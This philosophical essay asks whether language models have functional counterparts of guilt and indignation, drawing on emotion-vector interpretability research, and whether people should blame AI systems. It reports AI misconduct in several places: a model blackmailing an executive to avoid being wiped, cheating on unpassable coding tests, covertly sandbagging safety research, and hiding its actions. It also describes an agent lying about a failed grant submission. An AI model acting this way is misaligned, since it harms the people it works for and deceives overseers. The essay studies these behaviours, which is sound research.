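Researchers can partly check whether a language model represents its own fault by recording its internal activity while it writes and altering that activity to see what changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this method to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves somewhat like a person who has the emotion, and that its internal representations of the emotion help cause this. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything.

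Björnsson and Hess look for a "functional equivalent" of guilt by starting with what guilt does and asking whether a company can do it. Sofroniew and colleagues identify a "functional emotion" by starting with the word "guilty", finding the model activity associated with it, and then asking what that activity does. A model could therefore have a "guilty" pattern that performs few of guilt's functions.

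### Finding the vectors

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers. An emotion vector is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, including "angry", "indignant", "resentful", "guilty" and "remorseful". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who felt that way, twelve on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms. In one story for "guilty", a man trains a colleague in safety rules that he wrote after causing an accident and covering it up.

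They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m(guilty) is the average over the stories for "guilty", and m is the average over all the emotions, then the vector for guilt is:

v(guilty) = m(guilty) − m

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations, so that unrelated features of a text would affect the vectors less.

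To check the result, they searched a large collection of other documents for the passages that activated each vector most, and those passages expressed the right emotion. The vectors also activated when a situation only implied an emotion. For example, the "guilty" vector activated on a message from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday and been at a party instead. Changing only the dose in a message about a painkiller, from a safe amount to a life-threatening one, strengthened the activation of "afraid", so surface wording could not explain everything.

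Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activity while it writes. When they added the "guilty" vector, Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about how an unidentified man felt by writing that he was ashamed and considered himself a horrible person.

Similar vectors exist in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a replication in two small models with public weights, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, as in Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension along which the vectors differ corresponds to how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 largely acquired its vectors while learning to predict text, since predicting what a guilty or angry character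 will do next requires some grasp of guilt and anger.

When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, "indignant" was in the same group as "angry", "resentful" and "contemptuous", and "guilty" was with "remorseful", "sorry", "ashamed" and "sad". This fits Björnsson and Hess's lists, which include anger as part of indignation, and sadness and regret as part of guilt. But the researchers point out that a simple analysis of the emotion words themselves might produce a similar arrangement. The grouping shows that the model has learned how these concepts relate, which a well-read person who feels no guilt could also learn.

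The vectors are also not specific to the assistant. The model uses the same "guilty" vector for the user, a character in a novel and Claude. When a user asked it to write a monologue for a fictional AI that had started to pursue its own survival, the vector was active throughout. The vector's activity shows that guilt is relevant to the passage but doesn't show whose guilt it is.

### What steering does to conduct

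The main evidence that the vectors affect the model's behavior comes from a test in which the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex reads that it will be wiped in seven minutes, that an executive called Kyle is responsible, and that Kyle is having an affair. In one version of the test, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed Kyle in 22 percent of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the usual size of the model's activity raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

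Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail increased with small amounts of anger, peaked at about 2.5 percent of the usual activity, and fell with larger amounts. At 10 percent, the model wrote angrily about traitors and told the entire company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with.

Suppressing "nervous" also led to more blackmail. The unsteered model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead, whereas the less nervous one was confident and had few reservations. That concern looks a little like the internal check that Russell thinks people without moral emotions lack. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, in which steering toward pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and steering toward unpleasant ones reduced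 them. If that is right, unpleasant states can restrain a model somewhat as guilt restrains people. However, adding either "happy" or "sad" made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail Kyle, so the restraint doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's findings with research on biological emotions and finds only partial support for calling these states emotions. It objects that the vectors are consistent and discrete, whereas human emotions have variable neural signatures. This hardly matters for blame, since a functional equivalent may work by any mechanism. Its more serious objection is that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the vectors only modulate the model's output. A jump in blackmail from 22 to 72 percent does look like a change in motivation. But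 Björnsson and Hess also want guilt to keep a wrong in view when other things compete for attention, and none of the steering experiments tested for that.

### Five conditions

Based on Björnsson and Hess's lists, researchers could look for five conditions in a language model. With guilt, the wrongdoer is the model itself.

| Condition | Indignation | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at a wrongdoer | Partly shown | Untested |
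| Non-strategic | Untested | Untested, with some evidence against it |
| Open about its reason | Shown in some cases, absent in others | Shown in models trained to confess, absent in other cases |
| Eased by the other's apology | Untested | Does not apply |
| Leads to lasting change | Absent without a memory | Absent without a memory or retraining |

### Anger at what someone is doing

The best evidence of anything like indignation comes from a conversation with Sonnet 4.5 about a mobile puzzle game. The user said that young players on low incomes were spending heavily on the game's chance-based features, and asked how to increase their engagement. The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning before it replied, including the part that listed harms such as exploiting people's gambling tendencies. It was somewhat less active during the refusal and much less active during the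 offer to help with something else. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same vector active in training transcripts where the model refused to help someone exploit children.

This resembles the data case, since a user has done or proposed something wrong and the people it affects are not in the conversation. But it does not show indignation at the user. The "angry" vector does not represent a target, so any target the anger has must come from the rest of the model's reasoning, where the model did identify the request as the problem. The researchers also did not steer the model in this conversation, so it might have refused in the same way with the vector suppressed.

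The researchers also gave the model eight messages about injustices to third parties, such as a nurse whose hospital had destroyed her career because she reported the abuse of patients, and nine that insulted or threatened the model itself. It openly disapproved of the injustices but answered the insults calmly, and activation of the "angry" vector stayed low in response to them.

A different vector was active in those calm replies. The researchers derived it from dialogues in which a character was angry but seemed to be in another mood, and they call it "anger deflection". They think it represents an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker does not express, which would make it a representation of the conversation rather than the model's own suppressed resentment. Strengthening the deflection vectors had little effect on blackmail, and the effect would probably have been larger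 if they were suppressed rage. The vectors also respond to some compliments, and nobody has explained why.

If the pattern holds up, Sonnet 4.5 has something roughly like indignation but little or nothing like resentment. This is the reverse of Strawson's moral solipsist, who resents only injuries to himself. The obvious explanation is that developers of a commercial assistant want it to refuse harmful requests and stay polite to rude customers, and they can train for both. We can therefore learn little from the calm replies about what the model would be like with different training.

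### Apologies without a wrong

To show that a model has a counterpart of guilt, researchers would need to find that the relevant state arises because the model has wronged someone. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments on conduct measured blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and harshness, and none measured what the model did about a wrong it had committed.

One of their side results suggests that its apologies often have another source. Besides the vectors for a speaker's own emotion, they derived vectors for the emotion of the other speaker in a conversation. When they added the vector for "the other speaker is angry" to a conversation in which the user had written only a greeting, the model said it understood that the user was upset and apologised for the inconvenience. The three own-emotion vectors most similar to this one were "sorry", "guilty" and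 "docile". The researchers caution that such similarities may partly reflect how the model wrote the dialogues used to derive the vectors.

In the grant case, the researcher's angry message might therefore be enough to produce an apology and some activity in the "guilty" vector, even if the agent had not lied to her. A state that responds to another person's anger regardless of what one has done is closer to appeasement than to guilt. People appease one another too, but they can usually also feel guilty about things nobody has complained about.

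Training a model as an assistant may widen this gap. The researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on neutral and emotionally charged prompts. The largest average increase was 0.040, for "brooding", and the largest decrease was 0.030, for "spiteful". "Sorry" rose by 0.011 and "indignant" fell by about the same amount, while "guilty" and "remorseful" barely changed. These differences are what one would expect if training had taught the model to sound sorry without changing its guilt. But they are small, and the paper's sample prompts concern things like flattery and the model's retirement, so they may be weak evidence of how the model would react to having done harm.

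### Whether the response is strategic

The enraged version of Alex did not act strategically. It exposed the affair when it could have used it to put pressure on Kyle, and the researchers think that extreme anger had disrupted its planning. But the researchers had induced the anger themselves. Alex's complaint in that transcript was that the company was turning away from American interests, and exposing an affair is not a way to hold someone responsible for that. To meet the condition, the anger would also have to persist when acting on it would be pointless.

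Researchers could use the data case to test whether the reaction depends on what the assistant stands to gain. They could tell the assistant that its user ignores all criticism, or that she will cancel her subscription if it rebukes her, and see whether this makes the "angry" vector less active while the model decides what to write.

There is more evidence about apologies. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied four models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard version, two cooperators each received a penalty of 2 and two defectors each received a penalty of 6. If only one player defected, it received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers told two copies of the same model how an earlier round had gone and let each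 decide whether to apologise. They then showed both decisions to both copies and recorded what each did next.

Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other copy had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the other cooperated. Neither model's apologies seem to have much to do with fault. In a second experiment, a player who apologised could also offer to take on some of the other's penalty. When a copy of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected alone and made this offer, both copies cooperated in the next round. This did not happen with Claude or Mistral.

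Three of the main things guilt leads people to do are apologise, offer compensation and behave better afterwards, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini come closest to the pattern. It isn't clear why they behaved this way, because someone who wants to profit from future cooperation also has good reason to make amends. The models had to choose a reason for each decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust, future benefit and politeness, but Ufeoshi and colleagues treat the answers as stated explanations without assuming they are true. The compensation also changed only the penalties that the players saw before their final choice, so the models gave up less than it appeared.

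### Openness

Indignation is a way of holding someone responsible only if that person can find out what the complaint is. Many refusals meet this condition. In the gambling conversation, for example, the user could read why the model objected.

Other results show that a state can influence a model without showing in what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The model cheated about 5 percent of the time when they suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70 percent of the time when they strengthened it. Yet in one transcript with the vector strengthened, the reasoning was composed and methodical throughout. Asking the model how it feels does not reliably reveal such a state. When the researchers added the "guilty" vector, the model became more likely to describe itself as guilty, but in a sample reply it called itself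 attentive and ready to help. The researchers warn that penalising models for expressing negative emotions could teach them to conceal the states instead of removing them.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, apparently in connection with ethical doubts. Such a covert response fails the openness condition.

The condition matters even more for guilt, because guilt normally includes a disposition to admit what one did. Anthropic's report on tests of Claude Mythos Preview describes episodes in which the model hid what it had done while internal features related to rule-breaking or to avoiding suspicion were active. A feature, like an emotion vector, is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept. Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the July 2026 incident, sometimes takes reckless actions to further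 a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware of transgressing as it does so.

*White-Box Interpretability* also mentions features for guilt and shame that were active while Mythos Preview worked around a problem with a file. If that summary is accurate, this is the closest anyone has come to observing something like guilt in a language model about its own conduct. But guilt that neither stops a wrong nor leads to an admission lacks most of what makes guilt valuable to other people. These findings support only part of the first item on Björnsson and Hess's list, because a model can represent an action as forbidden without representing it as a wrong to anyone.

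Developers can train models to be more open about their misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had broken any instructions or cut corners. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted could lower the reward for its original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in about 4 percent of cases on average.

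This would have greatly helped the researcher in the grant case, since she would have known on Friday that nobody had filed her application. But it is weak evidence of guilt. The model confesses because someone asks it to, and its training deliberately lets it admit fault without penalty, whereas a guilty person is disposed to own up unasked and to accept some harsh treatment for it. A child who has been promised that he won't get into trouble may honestly explain how the window broke without being sorry. The confession also doesn't commit the model to behaving differently next time.

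### What happens after an apology

Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether anything like indignation in the model eases when the wrongdoer shows guilt, or grows when he doesn't. In the gambling conversation, the "angry" vector became less active even though the user hadn't apologized. They suggest that the model's refusal may have resolved the tension. Another possible explanation is that the model had stopped writing about exploitation.

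An experiment based on the data case would separate these explanations. After the assistant rebukes her, the user could reply that she is ashamed and will tell her co-authors tonight, that everybody invents a few numbers, or that she would now like help with her bibliography. If activation of the "angry" vector falls after the apology and rises after the excuse, that would be good evidence of a counterpart to indignation. If it falls just as far when she changes the subject, the apology had no effect of its own.

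The games provide slight evidence about behaviour. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini defected and then offered compensation, the copy it had defected against cooperated in the next round. To show that the offer caused the cooperation, researchers would have to find that the injured copy cooperates less often after an apology without compensation, or after no apology at all.

Some models can also withdraw from a person who mistreats them. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation with a user who is persistently abusive or keeps demanding harmful material. They were to use it only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed. Openly distancing oneself from a wrongdoer is one way people express indignation, and a user who changes course in time can avoid it. But the user can open a new chat immediately, and the model will respond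 as usual because it has forgotten him, not because it has forgiven him. The developer also decided when the models should leave, so their leaving is at least partly the application of a rule.

### What lasts

The emotion vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current passage and the words about to follow, so they do not persist even within a conversation. If Claude breaks off to write a story about a cheerful baker, the vectors will represent the baker's cheerfulness. A person who has just received terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a funny sentence.

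Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier to recognise a speaker's underlying emotion from the model's activity, including in dialogues where the speaker was hiding the emotion or talking about something else. The classifier did well on new dialogues of the same kinds. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

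They do not rule out a lasting state that their methods miss. A language model also needs one less than a brain does, because its attention mechanism lets it use any earlier part of the conversation as it writes each new word. This may be enough for accountability, since people don't feel guilty every minute either. If the grant agent looked up its earlier lie whenever the lie was relevant, and was more careful as a result, the researcher would have little reason to care whether its guilt had been continuously active in between.

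Nothing comparable connects one conversation with the next unless the agent has a separate memory or its developer retrains it. This is the clearest gap between current models and Björnsson and Hess's description of guilt, and it depends largely on how developers set up the systems.

Developers could also build in a substitute for guilt. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which AI agents needed power to survive and could take it from a forbidden grid. Some agents had a simulated hormone system, in which the stress hormone cortisol stood for guilt. These agents also used the forbidden grid under pressure, but afterwards they apologised and tried to make up for it. One tried to transfer some of its power to another agent, and another invited the others to discuss the problem instead of using the grid again.

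The agents explained that high cortisol was driving them to put things right, so they evidently knew their hormone levels and what these were supposed to mean. They may have been acting out guilt as an actor follows a stage direction. Even so, the signal had roughly the effect that guilt should have, and the agent's own misconduct triggered it without anyone getting angry first. The example includes no evidence that the agents behaved better after their cortisol had gone back down.

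Researchers could combine these methods in a similar experiment on the grant agent. They could compare an agent that knew the upload had failed and lied about it with one misled by a false confirmation, and have the user mention the missing application to both in the same friendly tone. If the "guilty" vector became active only in the agent that had lied, it would be tracking fault rather than the user's mood. Researchers could then suppress the vector and see whether that agent became less likely to admit the lie, contact the funder, and check its next submission. If so, the agent would have a state that arises from its own wrongdoing and helps to correct it, which is most of what Björnsson and Hess require of guilt.

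## Whether people should extend blame to AI systems

People already get angry at machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) mentions that after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, members of the public attacked other autonomous vehicles. They did so without first finding out whether the cars had desires or anything like guilt. If responsibility rests on human attitudes, as Strawson thought, enough anger of this kind might seem to make the cars responsible.

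De Mesel and Heyndels rejected the literal reading of Strawson because it implies that nobody could ever blame the wrong thing. A crowd can be wrong to blame a car, just as one person can. We need to ask separately whether people feel anger, whether it is fitting and whether it does any good. A commuter who kicks a ticket machine is angry, but his anger is neither fitting nor useful. Anger at a long-dead tyrant can be fitting even if it achieves nothing. A father who shouts at his two-year-old for running into the road may save her life, though she has done nothing to deserve anger.

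Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, applies the distinction between felt and fitting anger to technology. Suppose your phone fails while you are ordering running shoes on sale. You are angry because it has frustrated your plans, but taking revenge on it would be absurd. Tollon adds that people often go on feeling an emotion after judging it unfitting. So people would still resent AI systems even if there were a conclusive argument that nobody should.

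### What blaming a machine could achieve

The main case for extending blame to AI is that it would be useful. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) make this case without assuming that any machine is blameworthy. They argue that if blame would still do enough good when aimed at a new kind of target, people have a pro tanto reason to blame such targets, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. They have in mind systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. They consider six things that blame does for people.

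They give up only one aim of blame, retribution. They reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer, and they doubt that blame could make a machine suffer. Current systems probably feel nothing, there is no reason to think that blame frustrates their desires, and it is unclear whether they have interests that blame could harm.

Blame can also change a system's behaviour, if the system can recognise it and learn from it. Altehenger and Menges expect machines to respond to blame better than people do, because weakness of will can't prevent a system from acting on what it has learned, and a well-programmed system won't respond by blaming someone else. The July 2026 incident casts doubt on both claims. In the replays, most of the models attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This looks a good deal like weakness of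 will. During the incident itself, Claude Mythos 5 responded to the maintainer's warning by complaining that it was unfair.

Blame also starts conversations about what someone did and why it was wrong. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges thought that AI systems, including language models, could not explain or justify their decisions well enough for this. Language models now readily explain their decisions, although the reasons they give may not be the real ones. But Altehenger and Menges mainly argue that these conversations can be useful even if the machine can't reply. People still discuss the wrongs of slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago, and doing so helps the living to recognise moral reasons and act on them. People could learn in the same way from discussing a self-driving car that prioritises getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

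Pedestrians who condemn the car in protest similarly stand up for their own safety, whether or not the car understands them. Blame also signals the blamer's values to other people. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Someone who objects shows the customers it passed over that she is on their side.

In all three cases the audience is other people, so it isn't obvious that anyone has to blame the machine. A diner could tell the other customers that the restaurant should be ashamed of using such a robot. This would begin the same conversation, protest the same treatment and express the same solidarity, but it would be aimed at someone who could do something about it. Altehenger and Menges reply that the real culprit may be absent and that the victims may need support immediately. That is true, but people can condemn a restaurant when its owner isn't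 there.

A further difficulty is that blame works as a signal partly because it is nearly automatic and hard to fake, as Altehenger and Menges themselves point out. If the diner thinks the robot is no more to blame than any other appliance and scolds it for the customers' benefit, she is faking. Her motives may be good, but if blaming machines for show became normal, people would learn less about one another from blame. The signal is reliable only if people really do blame the robot, and then it matters whether they are right to blame it.

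The last function is managing relationships, an idea that draws on Scanlon's theory of blame. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens thinks drawing up the staff plan deserves the utmost care. An employer who found Stevens careless about it might give the job to someone else. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that takes over the staff plan and does it well for a long time, then starts to prioritize searching the internet for deals over the plan. The plans deteriorate, the staff quarrel, and the household stops relying on the system. Altehenger and Menges think the household's response serves the same function as the employer's response to Stevens would.

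They argue that Stevens being human makes no difference. When a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a stadium in Munich during a football match and injured two spectators, a donor could reasonably have responded by giving Greenpeace less for a while. It also doesn't matter that Greenpeace is made up of people, since owners change how they treat a pet that bites them.

This is the most convincing of the six, and it fits the grant case, where the researcher would probably file her next application herself. But people also stop relying on a car when its brakes fail, and they don't blame the brakes. The household's response is more than a loss of reliance because the system had priorities that differed from those its users could reasonably expect. So even the most useful kind of blame assumes that the machine has something like a will, though not that it deserves resentment.

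Altehenger and Menges offer another argument to readers who doubt that machines can be blameworthy. The usual objection to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is that it is unfair, because blame hurts. If blame can't hurt a machine, the objection no longer applies and the benefits of blame remain. This argument works only if machines have nothing to lose. The imagined AI system devoted to scientific discovery could lose its computing time because people wrongly blamed it, and that might be unfair even if it felt nothing. Blame can also be mistaken without being unfair, just as being terrified of a harmless spider is a mistake but does the spider no injustice.

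### Membership, partial responsibility and management

Gogoshin, Tigard and Tollon all start from Strawson's idea that we should look at how people actually hold one another responsible, but reach different conclusions about machines.

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Gogoshin argues that human practices set a lower standard for responsibility than philosophers suppose. People can't observe one another's motives. They praise someone who helps in order to impress bystanders as readily as someone who helps out of kindness, and they seldom ask anyone to explain a good deed. They reward and enforce behaviour that conforms to moral norms. Gogoshin concludes that a responsible agent is one that can reliably conform to those norms, and that a robot that could do this would be responsible and a member of the moral community. Membership in this sense would not give it the rights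 that sentient beings may have.

This gives practice a serious role without implying that blaming something is enough to make it responsible. Whether a robot meets the standard does not depend on whether people love or hate it. But the standard has an odd result in the grant case. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. If the grant agent lies to every user whose application fails, it lacks this capacity and is not responsible for any of the lies. If it has lied only once in a thousand applications, it may be responsible for that lie. Most people would think the habitual liar deserved at least as much blame.

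People respond to motives as well as behaviour, even though motives are hidden. They infer motives all the time, and they react differently to someone who treads on their hand by accident than to someone who does it out of contempt. Researchers can also record some of what happens inside a language model while it acts. This evidence is still hard to interpret, but it would be strange to judge language models only by their behaviour when they are the one kind of agent whose inner workings people can examine.

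Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. As Gogoshin summarises the argument, a machine that meets the requirements for one kind can be responsible in that way without meeting those for the others. This avoids having to choose between admitting machines to the moral community and keeping them out altogether. Tigard concedes that the result departs from the robust responsibility that people ascribe to each other.

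Tollon goes through the same three kinds and concludes that current AI systems have none of them, so the objective attitude fits in every case. Tollon argues that they have no character of their own, because whatever values they have come from the people who designed and deployed them. They can give technical explanations of what they did, but they can't justify it because they can't make judgments. They can't weigh other people's interests, so they can't show anyone too little regard. They also can't take up anyone's perspective, which Tollon thinks exempts them from accountability, as it exempts psychopaths.

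Tollon explicitly limited these claims to the systems of 2022, and they are harder to defend now. Nobody designed Mythos 5 to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code, so its conduct can't be inferred from its makers' values. A language model often changes its answer when someone gives it a new reason, which goes beyond giving a technical explanation. The claim about regard for others is the easiest to defend. The replays suggest that Mythos 5 could describe people's interests without giving them much weight, which may put it in a similar position to a psychopath.

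For a system like this, Tigard's division seems more useful than a single verdict because it lets the researcher judge the grant agent dishonest without first deciding whether to resent it. Tigard has also proposed "technological answerability", which Tollon describes as a system's ability to recognise when people want an answer and to provide one. For example, a streaming service could tell you whether it suggested a film because of your viewing history or because a studio paid for the suggestion. Tollon warns that companies might offer answers that satisfy people but conceal what matters. A language model trained to please its users may give such answers without anyone intending it.

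### Retraining and blame

Suppose the grant agent's developer retrains it until it reliably reports failed submissions. Developers usually respond to a faulty model this way, and retraining protects future users better than any rebuke would. Whether retraining also holds the agent accountable depends on how much it has in common with blame.

Blaming a person and training an AI model have a great deal in common, according to Gogoshin. A man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents him for it. Breaking the promise was wrong regardless of the resentment, but the resentment gives the man a separate reason to behave better, because he doesn't want to feel that way again. After enough episodes like this, he keeps his promises even when nobody would be angry. In this respect, Gogoshin writes, people are "programming one another".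 A developer who adjusts a model with rewards would be doing the same thing more efficiently.

But resentment usually comes with a complaint. The friend might say that he stood in the rain for two hours with a hired van. Gogoshin points out that a grown man already knew why he should keep his promise, so the complaint tells him nothing new about that. But he may not have thought about it while the match was on, and the complaint makes him do so. He can also answer the complaint. If he missed the move because he fell ill, and only passed the bar on his way home from the hospital, his friend should stop resenting him.

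Ordinary retraining gives an AI system no chance to respond. Training the grant agent on examples of honest reports would change it in the same way whether it had lied or had passed on a false confirmation from the funder's website. The developer wants to know what will produce better reports, which is the question people ask when they take the objective attitude.

Altehenger and Menges think a machine could learn from blame in two ways. In one, the system collects complaints and passes them to a human supervisor, who decides which are justified and changes the system's priorities. Here the supervisor, not the machine, understands the complaints. In the other, the system learns from the complaints directly. This is closer to what happens between people, but only if the system learns what the complaints are about. If it learns merely to avoid whatever makes users angry, a complaint about one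 failure might teach it to hide the next one better.

Tigard mentions both sanctions and this kind of learning from experience, and notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI that is more intelligent than people. This is a sensible warning about using sanctions to control machines. It also shows that sanctions are very different from blame, since people can properly resent someone much cleverer than they are, even if they have no power over him.

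Retraining could still be the outcome of holding an agent accountable. A court may send a speeding driver on a safety course, which isn't blame but follows a hearing where she could explain herself. A developer could ask the grant agent for its account, check this against the records, and retrain it only if they found that it had lied. Few developers would see the point of that condition, because a model that makes innocent mistakes needs fixing too.

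Another difference is that retraining a model can prevent further wrongs but leave nobody to make amends for earlier ones. The man from the sports bar is still the person who broke the promise, so he can apologise for it and his friend can forgive him. A retrained model may have no record of what its predecessor did and few of the dispositions that led to it. The maintainer in the July 2026 incident could be glad that Mythos 5.1 rarely attacks strangers in tests, but could hardly forgive it for what Mythos 5 did.

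### Whom people blame

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people would find it absurd to blame a machine. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this with 513 participants in the United States. Each participant read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill or nobody did because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser. Participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and what Jarvis knew and wanted.

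Participants in Stuart and Kneer's study considered the action equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot did it. Whether the agent knew about the pollution mattered most for judgments of both wrongness and blame, for the robot as much as for the employee. Participants could also say that the robot only "knew", in quotation marks, or merely had the information, but they were unwilling to treat its knowledge as metaphorical. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

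Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once people have actually been harmed, participants sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. The finding is tentative, because the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

In three experiments with 1,153 people, Lima and colleagues asked how much blame an AI system, its developers and its users each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system rejected a woman's job application. The system's output gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or cited her being a woman. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital system that classified a woman's heart attack symptoms as not urgent, after which she either recovered or died.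 The third, with 538 people, added cases of kidney failure and of racial discrimination.

When the AI gave a discriminatory reason, participants blamed its developer more, and to a lesser extent its user, but they blamed the AI itself hardly any more. When Taylor died, blame rose most for the hospital. Explaining a decision affected blame only if the explanation was discriminatory. The best predictor of how much participants blamed the AI was whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. The experimental conditions alone accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in blame of the AI, and adding the reasons participants gave raised this to about 44 percent.

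These experiments also bear on whether blaming an AI protects its makers. Participants whose stated reasons pointed to the AI's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, but they also blamed its developer about 0.3 points more, so blame was not simply shifting from the developer to the AI. However, Lima and colleagues also found that participants who didn't mention the developer or user when explaining their rating of the AI blamed the AI more than those who did, and in the second experiment they blamed the developer and user less. The evidence is therefore mixed, and because it comes from the reasons participants happened to give, it can't show that blaming the AI caused either pattern.

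Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* describes later experiments on real-world cases, such as software that labelled photographs in a racist way. Sometimes the researcher gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants tended to blame the AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind, and when they had to distribute blame, they tended to assign less to the company. This conflicts with the findings of Lima and colleagues, whose participants rated each party separately and could blame everyone as much as they liked. The difference in method may partly explain the conflict, because people who have to divide blame can assign more to the AI only by assigning less to someone else.

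Explanations have also had mixed effects on blame. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) found that people blamed a system less when it was made more transparent, but Lima and colleagues had found no such effect. In the 2024 paper's second study, blame depended on whether people thought each party had a duty to prevent the error and could have done so.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI with animals and objects. Participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, but they were more willing to see AI systems as able to do right or wrong. They judged a self-driving Tesla, the highest-rated system, to be about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. This suggests that many people don't think a machine has to feel anything to have some responsibility, which is in some tension with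 Shepherd's 2015 finding. However, a chimpanzee has only a little responsibility, and few people would demand an apology from one.

In real failures, a person and a machine have often both done something wrong. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used three studies with 628 people to examine how people assign blame and causal responsibility when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Earlier research had mostly looked at one agent at a time or at a machine under human supervision. The three studies are closer to the July 2026 incident than that research is, because both the institute and the model contributed to the incident.

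All these studies measure the blame people actually assign, and they capture it only partly. Lima and colleagues deliberately let participants decide what "blame" meant, so a rating of 5 could reflect anger, a calm judgment or the view that the machine caused the harm. The results are good evidence that people include machines when they allocate blame, weak evidence that people resent machines, and no evidence that resenting them would be fitting.

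### Makers who escape blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a "responsibility gap" was growing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he argued that as computer systems become more complex and people have less direct control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the systems do. If the systems aren't responsible either, there may be serious harms for which nobody is responsible.

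Blaming machines could widen this gap, even though it might seem to fill it, because a company has good reason to prefer that people blame its product. The experiments that Scimex describes add to this worry, since a company can easily give its product a name and a hobby. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can distract people from the real culprit, and that this sometimes outweighs the reasons for blaming it. They reply that in a true responsibility gap there is no culprit to distract anyone from, and that in other cases the benefits of blaming the machine may still outweigh the distraction.

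The second reply assumes that people can tell when they are facing a true gap. But they usually have to investigate the developer before they can conclude that it did nothing wrong, and people who have already blamed the machine have less reason to investigate. In the grant case, the developer might have known for months that its agent reported failed uploads as successes. The researcher should find out whether it did before she decides that only the agent is to blame.

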